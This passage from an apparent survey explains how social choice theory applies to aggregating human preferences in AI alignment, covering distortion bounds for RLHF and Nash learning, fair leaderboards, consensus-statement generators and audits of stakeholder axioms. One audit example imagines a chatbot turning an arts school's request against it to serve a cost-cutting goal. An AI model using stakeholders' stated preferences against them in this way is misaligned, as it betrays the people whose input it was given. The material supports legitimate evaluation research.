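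The example shows only that the distortion of majority voting is at least 1.75. But if the 60 people valued X at 0.01 and Y at 0, and the other 40 valued X at 0 and Y at 1, X would still win and the ratio would be about 67. The ratio grows without limit as the 0.01 shrinks toward 0.

Gölz and colleagues obtain finite bounds by assuming that people choose less consistently when they care less. Each person follows their own Bradley–Terry formula:

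P(chooses x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η × (u(x) − u(y))))

Here u(x) is the person's utility for x, and η (eta) measures how closely choices follow utilities. At η = 4.6, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the worse one 1% of the time. In the example, each of the 60 people who find X slightly better would pick it 61% of the time, and the other 40 would almost always pick Y, so Y would win about 63% of the comparisons. X wins most comparisons only if η is above about 16.

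People's inconsistency therefore reveals something about how strongly they feel, but it exaggerates small differences. At η = 4.6, the chance of choosing a response rises at a rate of 1.15 per unit of utility when the gap is close to zero. Across a gap of one full unit, it rises by only 0.49 in total, from 50% to 99%. The ratio of 1.15 to 0.49 is 2.34. The same ratio for any η is:

K(η) = (η / 2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

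Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below K(η) when there are many possible responses. Nash learning, the method based on maximal lotteries, achieves exactly K(η). A reward model with no limit on training strength leads to the Borda winner. Its distortion is at most K(η)², and for large η it is at least about η, which is twice Nash learning's distortion.

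| η | Chance of picking a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for the Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof that no method can do better uses a population whose answers don't reveal which reply is best. In an example with η = 4.6 and a long list of replies, about 18.7% of people value one special reply at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 81.3% value the special reply at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The special reply has an average utility of 0.187, which is 2.3 times the 0.081 of any other. But every pairwise comparison splits 50 to 50, because the strong preferences of the minority exactly offset the weak preferences of the majority. The data look the same whichever reply is special, so no method can identify it better than chance.

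### When training limits make the loss larger

Gölz and colleagues show that reward models can do far worse than the table suggests when a limit keeps the trained model close to its original behaviour. In their example, nearly all the comparisons among three responses involve response c, which the original model almost never writes. The limit keeps c rare, so in practice training can only shift the model between a and b. Raters seldom compared those two directly, and fitting the comparisons with c makes the reward model less accurate on that pair. It scores b above a, although a is much better on average. In examples of this kind, distortion grows exponentially with η. Nash learning keeps the bound K(η) because it compares the model only with alternatives that the limit allows.

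The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the responses that raters compare and the responses that the model writes. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, studied a version of RLHF that truncates the fitted scores before training. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, report that the bound on this version's distortion grows only in proportion to η, as it does for Nash learning, if developers draw both responses in each pair independently from the original model. The constant could still be larger than for Nash learning. An evaluator should therefore ask where the comparison pairs came from before rejecting a reward model because of the exponential result.

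A worst-case bound also doesn't show how much welfare a typical population loses. Brodkey and colleagues tested this with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person for training, and measured welfare on held-out ratings. Their simulated tasters always chose the coffee they had rated higher, a case in which K(η) is infinite. Under Nash learning, the worst-served of six overlapping groups had an average ratio of 1.28.

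That is reassuring, but the researchers required both the trained choice and the ideal choice to stay fairly close to an even lottery over the coffees. This limits how large the ratio can get. People may also differ more over medical or political advice than over coffee. To estimate the loss for a particular system, a developer can ask a sample of users for numerical ratings as well as comparisons. Calculating a ratio from these ratings still requires assuming that one person's 0.6 means the same as another's.

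### What one comparison per person hides

Average welfare isn't the only possible aim. Utilitarian welfare adds up everyone's utility, egalitarian welfare is the utility of the worst-off person, and Nash welfare multiplies the utilities together. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The two tie on utilitarian welfare. The egalitarian aim favours the response worth 2 to everyone, and so does Nash welfare, since for two people the products are 4 and 3. (Nash welfare and Nash learning share only the name of the mathematician John Nash.)

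A single comparison from each person doesn't provide enough information to pursue these more egalitarian aims. If raters split evenly between a blunt reply and a cautious one, they could be indifferent, or they could form two camps with strong views. A compromise might serve the two camps better than either reply.

Developers can tell these two populations apart by asking each rater to compare a second pair of replies, one blunt and one cautious, to a different prompt. Indifferent raters will choose the same style twice only about half the time, while raters with strong views will do so almost every time. Halpern and colleagues report two proofs along these lines for models in which a person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population, and developers can then optimise for any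 of the three kinds of welfare.

Asking people to choose the best of three responses can do something similar. Someone who picks C from A, B and C has ranked it above both others, which gives developers two linked comparisons from one person. Halpern and colleagues cite a result that answers to such questions are enough to recover the distribution of preferences almost completely, again under assumptions about how preferences are structured. Response times may help too, since people tend to answer slowly when a choice is close.

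Extra answers are useful only if the method tracks who gave them. Some rules, including the Borda count and Nash learning, give an option that loses every head-to-head vote no more than an even share of the probability. Gölz and colleagues prove that K(η) remains a lower limit for any such rule, however many comparisons each person makes. In the first example, Y loses its only head-to-head vote when people choose consistently. A method that reliably picks Y must therefore sometimes overrule a majority, which many people would consider a fault.

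Real datasets often contain too few answers from each person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes a dataset in which 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes to rank language models, fewer than three votes each on average.

### Groups that lose every time

Some complaints would remain even with better data on strength of feeling. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that strong training under either RLHF or Nash learning gives a group with barely over half the population its preferred response every time, the same all-or-nothing result that the majority test requires. If the two groups feel equally strongly, this result maximises average welfare, so the smaller group's objection has to be about fairness.

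Proportional representation requires that a cohesive group receive influence in proportion to its size. A system that chooses between two responses could do this by giving each group's favourite with a probability equal to the group's share. If the output is a ranking or a set of statements, the system could give each group a proportional share of the places.

LMArena, a website where users vote between answers from two unnamed language models, ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) show in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* how such a ranking can fail a large group. Suppose 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The leaderboard uses the majority's order. If users try only the top three models, the 40% see only a, b and c, the three they like least.

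An evaluator can't detect this problem from the vote totals alone. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population, with ten equally common rankings, that has the same 60 to 40 split on every pair. Each person's favourite in that population is a, b or c, so the same top three suits everybody. An evaluator needs several answers from each user to tell the two populations apart.

Haghtalab and colleagues test leaderboards with a property called local stability. A top-k list is locally stable if, for every model left off it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. A ranking passes if its top-k list is locally stable for every k. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c. This exceeds the permitted third, so the top three fails, as do the top four and top five. Moving f to second place makes all three lists stable, because each camp's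 favourite then appears in every list of two or more.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose building a list in rounds:

1. Choose a small set of models that suits many users, judged by comparing it with other possible sets.
2. Set aside the users it suits.
3. Choose a smaller set for the users who remain, and repeat until the list is full.

To produce a complete ranking, the method builds lists of 1, 2, 4, 8 models and so on, and adds each list's new models below the earlier ones. The proof guarantees only that the share of users who prefer an omitted model to everything on a list of k models is at most about 16/k. For lists of 16 or fewer models, this bound is 100% or more, so it guarantees nothing. The guarantee for complete rankings is about four times weaker.

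The evidence for short lists therefore comes from simulation. The researchers simulated users choosing among 20 leading models, with preferences clustered around LMArena's actual rankings for 20 kinds of prompt. The Bradley–Terry ranking failed for the top four and top five when users in a cluster closely agreed. Two versions of the new method passed for every list length. However, the method chooses which pairs each user sees, and the number of pairs it needs grows with the length of the list. A website whose users cast two or three votes each would have to ask them for more.

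Local stability is also weaker than full proportional representation. In the first population, a top four of a, f, e and d would be locally stable because it includes each camp's favourite. But 60% of users would have only one of their three preferred models on the list, while the other 40% would have all three. Haghtalab and colleagues mention a stronger condition that entitles a group large enough for several places to several, but they leave open how many comparisons it would take to achieve.

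### Maximising the worst-off group's reward

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. It works as follows:

1. Sort raters into groups by alternating between two steps: assign each rater to the reward model that best explains their choices, then refit each group's reward model.
2. Calculate the average reward that the language model's responses earn from each group's reward model.
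3. Train the language model to raise the lowest of these averages, with the usual penalty for drifting from its original behaviour.

If the two groups are the 60 and the 40 from the first example, and the rewards are their true utilities, the method would choose X and Y equally often. Each group would then have an average utility of 0.55, and any other mix would leave one group with less.

| Aim | Chance of Y | Average for the 60 | Average for the 40 | Overall average |
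|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 0% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Match the groups' sizes | 40% | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Raise the lowest group average | 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Maximise average welfare | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Compared with always choosing Y, the max-min solution gives each of the 60 people 0.05 more and each of the other 40 people 0.45 less. A utilitarian would reject it, but an egalitarian would accept it because the 60 would otherwise be the worse-off group.

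The method depends on comparing rewards across groups, but pairwise choices don't provide a common scale. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, so subtracting 0.5 from both of the larger group's scores, which leaves 0.1 for X and 0 for Y, doesn't change its predictions. But the larger group would then be the worse-off group in any mix that includes Y, so the method would always return X. Developers have to set each group's zero point themselves, and this choice can decide the result.

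The result also depends on how developers group the raters. The method ignores group size, so a cluster of ten unusual raters can have as much effect as a cluster of 10,000. Developers also can't sort anonymous raters into groups when each has made only one comparison.

Brodkey and colleagues raise another problem with a related method that minimises the largest training loss of any group. A group that isn't the worst off may still get a much worse result than a system could give it. They instead compare each group's result with the best one available to that group, and let the system respond differently to different users. With each user's group as an input, the chatbot in the example could give X to the 60 and Y to the 40. Average welfare would then be 0.76, higher than any single choice for everyone could achieve.

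This is harder when groups overlap, because a user may be a parent, a coffee expert and over 60 but still gets only one answer. Brodkey and colleagues propose keeping a separate lottery over responses for each group and combining the lotteries for the groups to which a user belongs. With enough data, every group's distortion under this method is at most K(η), and it approaches 1 for groups whose members share a favourite. In the coffee study, the ratio for the worst-served group fell from 1.28 under Nash learning to 1.08. Serving everyone a coffee at random scored 1.12, also better than Nash learning, which had raised average welfare across the population but lowered it for several groups. In a second test, a language model imitated 16 kinds of reader and rated six answers to why the sky is blue, and the ratio fell from 1.36 to 1.07. Both tests rely on groups that the researchers selected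 in advance, partly because their preferences differed from the average, so they don't show how much the method would help groups nobody had identified.

### Matching a set of reward models to the spread of opinion

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) avoids naming groups. As Brodkey and colleagues explain, it fits a set of reward models so that, for every pair of responses, the share of models preferring one response matches the share of raters who prefer it. The procedure has three steps:

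1. Record how raters split on each pair, for example 60 to 40.
2. Adjust the reward models and their weights until the models' combined votes reproduce the splits.
3. Train a separate version of the language model on each reward model.

A weighted set of reward models can represent majority cycles, which a single score can't. Ana, Ben and Chloe disagreed about how a chatbot should answer a medical question, and three equally weighted reward models would reproduce all three of their two-to-one splits exactly.

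Halpern and colleagues list several ways to use the trained versions. A system could show users several answers side by side, write a consensus statement from them, use the version that best fits a user's stated preferences, or choose a version at random each time. Random choice keeps responses varied, which suits creative writing. In the example with X and Y, it would return Y 40% of the time and give an average welfare of 0.52. That is higher than the average welfare from the majority's choice, but the method doesn't account for how much more strongly the 40 people feel.

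Matching the splits also doesn't guarantee that the reward models resemble real groups. The two leaderboard populations have the same split on every pair, so two reward models weighted 60 to 40 would fit both populations perfectly, and so would ten equally weighted models. If developers prefer the smallest set that fits, they will conclude there are two opposed camps even when everyone's favourite is a, b or c. An evaluator could check by asking new raters for complete rankings and comparing them with the reward models' rankings.

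### Writing a representative set of statements

Proportional representation can also apply to opinions that people express in their own words. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model to write a short list of statements that represents a whole group of participants. With 100 participants and five statements, each statement should stand for 20 people. The process is as follows:

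1. Participants answer survey questions in free text.
2. The language model writes a statement intended to please some 20 participants as much as possible. More exactly, it tries to maximise the 20th-highest rating that the statement would receive.
3. The language model predicts how each participant would rate the statement, and the process assigns it to the 20 with the highest predicted ratings.
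4. The process sets those 20 people aside and repeats the steps for the others until it has five statements.

The list counts as representative unless there is some other statement that a group of 20 or more people would all give at least a certain rating, say 4 out of 5, while each of them rates their assigned statement lower than that.

If the language model performs both tasks perfectly, no such complaint can arise. Suppose a group of 20 did have one, and consider the first round in which the process set aside any of its members. All 20 were still available when that round began, so the model could have written the statement they wanted, which all 20 would have rated at least 4. The statement it actually wrote must have done at least as well, so everyone assigned to it rated it at least 4. That includes a member of the group, which contradicts the complaint.

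The researchers tried the process on a survey about how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. Their list had five statements, and 93 out of 100 participants said it represented them "mostly" or "perfectly". That is a high figure for such a short list, but it can't confirm the guarantee, which covers every statement the model might have written. A vague statement could also score well because few people would object to it. Evaluators can test for this by showing participants a list produced by a simpler method and checking whether it scores as well.

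### Representing harmful views

A system that represents every large group will also represent groups with harmful aims. Suppose 20 of the 100 participants want chatbots to insult immigrants. If no other statement satisfies them, a representative list of five statements has to include one that expresses their view. MaxMin-RLHF could go further and put their wishes first in training if they were the group with the lowest reward.

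One reply is that recording an opinion is different from acting on it. Officials who read the five statements learn that a fifth of participants hold this view, and can still reject it. Omitting the view would make the list represent public opinion less accurately. This defence works for a report to decision-makers, but not for a chatbot that picks a reward model at random, because the chatbot would act on the view by insulting some of its users.

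A stronger reply is that developers could first exclude responses that violate people's rights or fall below a minimum standard of accuracy, such as the one Kazeev and Phan propose, and then represent groups proportionally in choosing among the rest. Halpern and colleagues report similar calls to limit personalisation, which can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

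Defenders of proportional representation can also argue that ignoring minorities removes harmful views only when the majority is right. In the antibiotics example the majority was wrong, and a proportional system would at least have included the other patients' answer.

Whoever sets limits on which views to include can label an unpopular but harmless opinion as harmful. Limits can also exclude a large share of views, as in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, where moderation removed about three-quarters of the participants' statements. An evaluator who checked representation only among the remaining statements could miss the removal of an entire group's statements. Developers should therefore publish the grounds for exclusion and how many people supported each excluded view.

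## Testing whether the finished system follows the preferences it was given

Views that pass moderation can still be lost later. Huang and colleagues trained a model on their publicly drafted constitution, but reading the constitution can't show whether the model learned to follow it. A language model that drafts a consensus statement may also omit a point or word it too vaguely, even if a fair vote then picks the best draft. The finished system therefore needs its own tests, whatever aggregation rule its developers chose.

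### Counting how often a system breaks an axiom

Bachmann and colleagues treat the finished system as a function f. It takes a user's query X and the stated preferences P₁ to Pₙ of n stakeholders, and returns an answer Y:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

In one example, a chatbot helps school students choose a degree. The education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships and entry requirements, and eight institutions each want to be featured prominently. An evaluator can test the chatbot by changing these requests and seeing how its answers change, without knowing how it uses the requests.

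The participation axiom then becomes a comparison of two answers. Stakeholder i must find the answer that takes i's preference into account at least as good as the answer that leaves it out:

with i's preference: f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ)

without i's preference: f(X, P₁, …, Pᵢ₋₁, Pᵢ₊₁, …, Pₙ)

Instant runoff can fail this test, as the 23 ballots from the earlier example show. A wins there, which is the worst result for the nine voters who ranked B, C, A. If four of them had stayed home, B would have had the fewest first-place votes, its remaining votes would have gone to C, and C would have beaten A by 11 to 8.

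An AI system can also fail by using people's requests as information for pursuing some other goal. Suppose an arts school asks a chatbot to mention its new studios. If the chatbot mainly tries to keep students' costs down, it may infer from the request that the school's fees are high and recommend the school less often.

### A small audit

An evaluator could audit such a chatbot with five stakeholders and 40 questions from students. For each question, the evaluator collects one answer based on all five requests and five more that each leave out a different request. Each stakeholder then compares the full answer with the one that left out its own request, without knowing which is which. This takes 240 answers and gives 200 comparisons.

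| Stakeholder | Prefers the answer with its request | No preference | Prefers the answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education authority | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| Parents' association | 16 | 21 | 3 |
| Large university | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| Technical college | 14 | 22 | 4 |
| Arts school | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| Total | 74 | 100 | 26 |

The last column counts violations, so the violation rate is 26 out of 200, or 13%. Some of these violations may be accidents, because language models often give different answers to the same input. To find out, the evaluator can generate pairs of answers from identical inputs and ask the stakeholders to compare those too. If they prefer the second answer 8% of the time and the first equally often, chance alone produces a violation rate of about 8%. The first four stakeholders' combined rate of 7.5% is therefore no cause for concern, but the arts school's rate is 35%, which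 readers can't see from the overall rate of 13%.

The evaluator should also report the other columns, because a chatbot that always gave the same answer, whatever people preferred, would have a violation rate of zero but nothing in the first column.

The unanimity and majority tests are difficult to apply because a chatbot could give countless other answers. An evaluator can sample some of them and count how often everyone, or a majority, prefers a sampled answer to the actual one. This works only if the sample includes good alternatives, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest that stakeholders could propose some themselves. They consider it more practical to compare the actual answer with the one the system gives when it receives no requests. If every stakeholder prefers the answer given without requests, collecting their preferences has made the result worse. This test needs only two answers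 per question, but it is easy to pass because the system only has to do slightly better than it would with no requests.

One answer can rarely satisfy everybody, so Bachmann and colleagues also recommend looking for stakeholders who repeatedly lose out. Proportional representation across a series of decisions would entitle each of the five stakeholders here to influence at least 8 of the 40 answers. The arts school got a better answer on only 6, though this is a rough measure of influence.

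An audit like this has several limits. With 200 independent comparisons, a measured rate of 13% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 18%, but these comparisons aren't fully independent because each full answer appears in five of them. A set of questions about engineering would probably have missed the arts school's problem. If the evaluator uses a reward model to predict the stakeholders' judgements, the model's mistakes will look like violations or conceal them. If the system learned the preferences in training, leaving one out means retraining it, which may cost too much. Bachmann and colleagues propose these measures without applying them to a real system, so they offer no benchmark for whether 13% is high.

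### Which opinions summaries lose

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well language models summarise the thousands of comments that a public consultation can produce. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tariffs and tipping. Five models wrote 750 summaries from samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote their own opinion and then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for policymakers.

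The researchers used 3,600 of these ratings to train a small language model as an automatic judge and kept 900 to test it. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose language model. The trained judge is much better than the usual alternative but still unreliable at judging whether a summary represents a particular person. It also ranked the five models differently from people on representativeness, with a rank correlation of 0.60. With only five models, chance would produce a match at least that close about one time in six.

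The researchers then had the judge score summaries by 18 models. Average scores ran from 0.55 to 0.62. A difference of 0.125 corresponds to one point on the raters' scale, so the best and worst models were just over half a point apart. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, but rose almost no further between 100 and 300.

The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives, to see whose views the summaries left out. They asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The summaries represented those who said yes less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs (about two-thirds of a rating point) and about 0.02 on AI. Opinions that the researchers identified with software as unusual in content scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. For opinions picked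 at random, the gap was at most 0.002.

The two methods mostly identified different people. Those who felt they were in a minority often had fairly common views but expressed them tentatively, like the person who wanted more data before judging tariffs. The software picked out people with rare arguments or experiences who didn't see themselves as unusual. One thought tariffs would restart conversations about race, and another used AI for advice on brewing kombucha.

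Part of the gap may come from the judge, which was trained on few unusual opinions and may be worse at recognising them in a summary. The researchers could test this by asking the people who hold those opinions to rate the summaries. A low score also doesn't prove that a summary is unfaithful, since a short summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave out some rare ones. An evaluator needs a stated rule for what a summary must include, such as any argument made by at least 5% of participants, and can then check whether those arguments appear.

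### Definite answers to questions that have none

A system can also add preferences that nobody expressed. Suppose Dana ranks four health services in the order scans, blood tests, physiotherapy and foot care. Her ranking doesn't show whether she would rather have scans and foot care or blood tests and physiotherapy, because it doesn't show how much more she values scans than the rest.

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, put questions like this to GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B. They matched each type of unanswerable question with a similar answerable one and asked each type 30 times. Accuracy was much lower on the unanswerable questions, and close to zero in several settings. On questions like Dana's, all four models almost always chose the bundle that contained the person's favourite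 item, even when that bundle had one item and the other had 20. Their answers seldom included a note that this was an assumption, and counting those that did as correct hardly changed the results.

The models did better when they could choose "not enough information" from a list of answers. This helped Gemini recognise some unanswerable questions, but it led Claude to choose that option even when the rankings contained the answer. Letting the models write and run code eliminated the mistakes they made on long lists of preferences. But they then got every question like Dana's wrong, because they wrote the same assumption into their programs.

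Sometimes a request is impossible even when the system has everyone's complete preferences. Suppose a system must pair two patients with two doctors so that no patient and doctor from different pairs would both be at least as happy with each other as with their assigned partners. If everyone is indifferent, both possible pairings fail. GPT-5.2 was good at recognising impossible requests with ten participants, but with 30 it did no better than the other models. When the researchers told the models they could report that no solution existed, the models caught more of the impossible cases but also rejected many solvable ones.

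Newer models may do better. But an evaluator can include such questions in any audit, as long as the audit also includes answerable ones. Otherwise a system could score well by always declining to answer.

### Predictions that depend on how one asks

Some systems use a language model to predict how much a person would value each option, then combine the predictions. This assumes that the model's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose hotel A costs $150 and hotel B costs $200, and the model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $180 for A and $240 for B. B is then the better offer by $10, because it costs $40 less than the traveller would pay, while A costs only $30 less. If the evaluator asks the model how much B's price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive, the answer should be a $10 increase. An answer of a $25 decrease would imply that A is the better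 offer, which contradicts the model's earlier estimates.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, looked for contradictions in the preference judgments of six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They wrote nine descriptions of travellers and tenants and 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, and asked each question 15 times. For every model, they rejected the hypothesis that its average answers came from one consistent set of valuations.

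Even with the best-fitting valuations, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. Depending on the model, the two ways of asking gave significantly different results in 42% to 88% of comparisons and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 13%.

These tests measure consistency, so they don't show which answer is closer to what the traveller wants. People contradict themselves too, and Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so the models may be no less consistent than the travellers they stand in for. For a system that combines predictions, the contradictions matter in practice if they change the collective choice. To test this, an evaluator can collect the predictions in both ways, apply the same aggregation rule to each set, and count how often the winner changes.

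### How the Habermas Machine predicts an election

The Habermas Machine, which drafts statements of common ground for small groups, also relies on predicted preferences, but its developers trained it on people's actual rankings. Its reward model takes one member's opinion and one candidate statement as input and predicts how much that member would agree with the statement. The system repeats this for every member and candidate, turns the predictions into rankings, and combines the rankings using the Schulze method. After the group criticises the winning statement, the system uses predicted rankings again to choose among revised candidates.

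The Schulze method resolves majority cycles by comparing chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its narrowest victory. Among the 23 voters, A beats B with 12 votes, B beats C with 13 and C beats A with 15. B wins because it ranks above both A and C. It ranks above A because the chain from B through C to A has a strength of 13, while A's direct win over B has a strength of 12. It ranks above C because its direct win has a strength of 13, while the chain from C through A to B has a strength of 12.

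In the experiments by Tessler and colleagues, participants also ranked the candidate statements themselves, before and after the criticisms, and then chose between the initial winner and the revised one. An evaluator can apply the Schulze method to the participants' rankings and to the system's predicted rankings, and see how often the winners differ. If they often differ, the predictions are inaccurate. If the winner is the same but seems unfair, the problem is in the voting method or the drafts.

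Participants rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a modest majority, just over 56%, preferred the machine's statements. Groups were also less divided after using the machine, but groups whose members only shared their opinions were not. When the developers removed parts of the system, they found that the predicted election contributed most to participants' approval. They later replicated their findings with a demographically representative sample of the UK population.

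The initial statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. The revised statements gave minorities more than their proportional share, but participants approved of the revised statements more. This may be a good outcome, since the people who dislike a statement have the most reason to criticise it, and taking their criticisms seriously can make it more acceptable. But a developer who promised proportional weight and measured only approval would have recorded an improvement even though the system no longer followed that rule.

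Critics have mostly questioned the machine's purpose. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's objection that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, didn't think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. In the same survey, Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that technical solutions of this kind take the politics out of public decisions. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. These objections matter more if officials use the machine to replace public debate than if a committee uses it to draft a joint statement.

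*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine has a more practical limit, because it gives participants no information and assumes they already know the subject. If most participants wrongly believed that antibiotics cure colds, it could produce a well-written statement of that mistake.

### Building a statement one token at a time

A voting method that chooses among drafts cannot add a minority's main concern if every draft omits it. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, therefore apply fairness criteria while the system is writing. They treat a language model's choice of each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a small collective decision.

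One method represents each participant by a copy of a language model that has been given that participant's opinion. The probability this copy assigns to a token shows how well the token fits the opinion. Perplexity measures the fit of a whole statement, and lower is better. A perplexity of 3 means that the copy gave the tokens a probability of about one in three on average. If one statement has perplexities of 2, 2 and 9 for three participants and another has 5, 5 and 6, the method chooses the second, because its highest perplexity is 6 rather than 9.

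Checking every possible statement would take far too long, so the system uses beam search. It keeps the four best partial statements, extends each with several possible tokens, and again keeps the best four, repeating this until the statement is complete. Another version, finite lookahead, examines a few tokens ahead before choosing each one.

Blair and Larson compared these methods with two others on questions from the Habermas Machine experiments. One writes several drafts and keeps the one with the best worst-case perplexity. The other runs the Habermas Machine's published code with a small, general-purpose language model. In a second test, they used a different model to write the statements and asked GPT-4.1 to rank six methods' statements from each participant's point of view.

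| Method | First test: worst perplexity for any participant | Second test: worst rank for any participant, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 | 5.80 |
| Best of 4 drafts (5 in the second test) | 6.35 | 5.33 |
| Best of 50 drafts | not tested | 3.33 |
| Habermas Machine code | 9.67 | 5.40 |

Lower is better in both columns. Beam search wins the first test easily, but that test uses the measure beam search tries to optimise. Under GPT-4.1's rankings, it does only slightly better than the Habermas Machine code, finite lookahead does worse, and writing 50 drafts and picking one beats them all. The participants themselves did not judge the results. In a separate check using 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion, Blair and Larson found that probabilities of this kind had a fairly low correlation with how much people agreed.

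General wording may also get a better perplexity score because it is easier to predict. In a trial using 41 residents' opinions about improving their county in Kentucky, beam search scored 3.29 and the Habermas Machine code scored 14.08, where lower is better. The Habermas Machine statement mentioned traffic cameras, renters' rights and support for refugees, while the beam search statement referred more broadly to housing, transport and making everyone feel welcome.

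Blair and Larson can prove a fairness guarantee only when the system picks a statement by lottery. They choose the probabilities that maximise the product of the participants' expected results. If six people care only about statement S and four only about statement T, the lottery picks S 60% and T 40% of the time. No group can use its share of the probability to get something better for itself. The guarantee covers only the statements the system considered, and it depends on the language model's copies representing people accurately. Blair and Larson recommend using the results as material for further discussion, not as binding decisions.

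### Whether endorsement shows that a statement is faithful

Unanimous endorsement can't show that a statement reflects a group's views, because members might endorse the same statement if the majority held the opposite view. Suppose three of five members oppose lowering the voting age and two support it, and the system writes that young people deserve a say in politics and that any change needs careful thought. All five might endorse this statement, and all five might also endorse it if three supported the change and two opposed it.

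Endorsement can also rise for reasons unrelated to fidelity. People may prefer a statement because it is better written, which matters when an evaluator compares a language model with human mediators who had to write quickly. They may also have changed their minds during the discussion, as many participants did in the Habermas Machine experiments. Members who haven't read the other opinions can judge only whether the statement fits their own. A faithful statement may also get less support than a vague one. For example, if it reports that most of the group opposes lowering the voting age, the two members who favor lowering it may refuse to endorse the statement.

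People may judge a system's results fair even when it keeps changing its rule. *Consensus vs. Dissent* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026) describes a system that recommends restaurants to groups of five. For each group, it works out what six aggregation rules would recommend, and a language model trained on people's past judgements picks the result it predicts people will like best. When 284 outside raters judged recommendations for fictional groups on a scale from −3 to 3, the system scored 0.82 for fairness and the best fixed rule scored 0.61, although the overall differences in fairness between methods were not statistically significant. One common rule is to pick the restaurant with the highest total rating, but the system did so for only 6 of the 16 groups. A company that had promised to follow that rule could therefore have broken its promise and still been rated fair.

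Low endorsement is more informative than high endorsement, particularly when mainly one side withholds it, because it gives an evaluator a reason to look for a missing argument. To test fidelity more directly, an evaluator can run the system on two sets of opinions that differ only in which side has the majority, then ask new readers to guess which set produced each statement. If they do no better than chance, the statements don't convey what the majority thought, however many people endorsed them.

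## Testing resistance to strategic answers and manipulation

Fidelity tests compare a system's output with the preferences it received, so they can't show whether people reported those preferences honestly. Anyone who cares about the result has a reason to manipulate it, whether by misreporting their own preferences, changing who takes part or what participants believe, or interfering with a language model that combines the answers. A defence against one method may not stop the others, so an evaluator has to test for each.

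### When lying pays

The 100 patients who ranked three replies about a body scan gave A 110 Borda points, B 107 and C 83. Of these patients, 23 prefer C to B and B to A. C is too far behind to win, but if four of the 23 falsely rank B first and C second, B gains four points and beats A by 111 to 110. These four patients then get a result they prefer by misreporting their views.

The 40 patients who rank A first and B second can retaliate by falsely ranking B last. Two of them would be enough to put A back in first place. If all 40 do it, C wins with 119 points, although C is the reply they like least and loses to both of the others head to head.

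A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that accept every possible combination of rankings, pick a single winner without using chance, and have at least three possible winners. Any such rule is either a dictatorship, in which the same person's favourite always wins, or open to manipulation, which means that for at least one combination of rankings somebody gets a better result by lying.

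Relaxing a condition can ensure that voters gain nothing by misreporting their preferences. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, as is a rule that draws one voter at random and follows that voter's first choice.

The theorem also doesn't show how often people can benefit from lying. The four patients had to know that B was just behind A and that C had no chance of winning, and a paid rater who sees a few pairs of replies seldom has this kind of information. An organised group that could compare successive versions of a chatbot might be able to infer it.

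### Why exaggeration moves a mean but not a median

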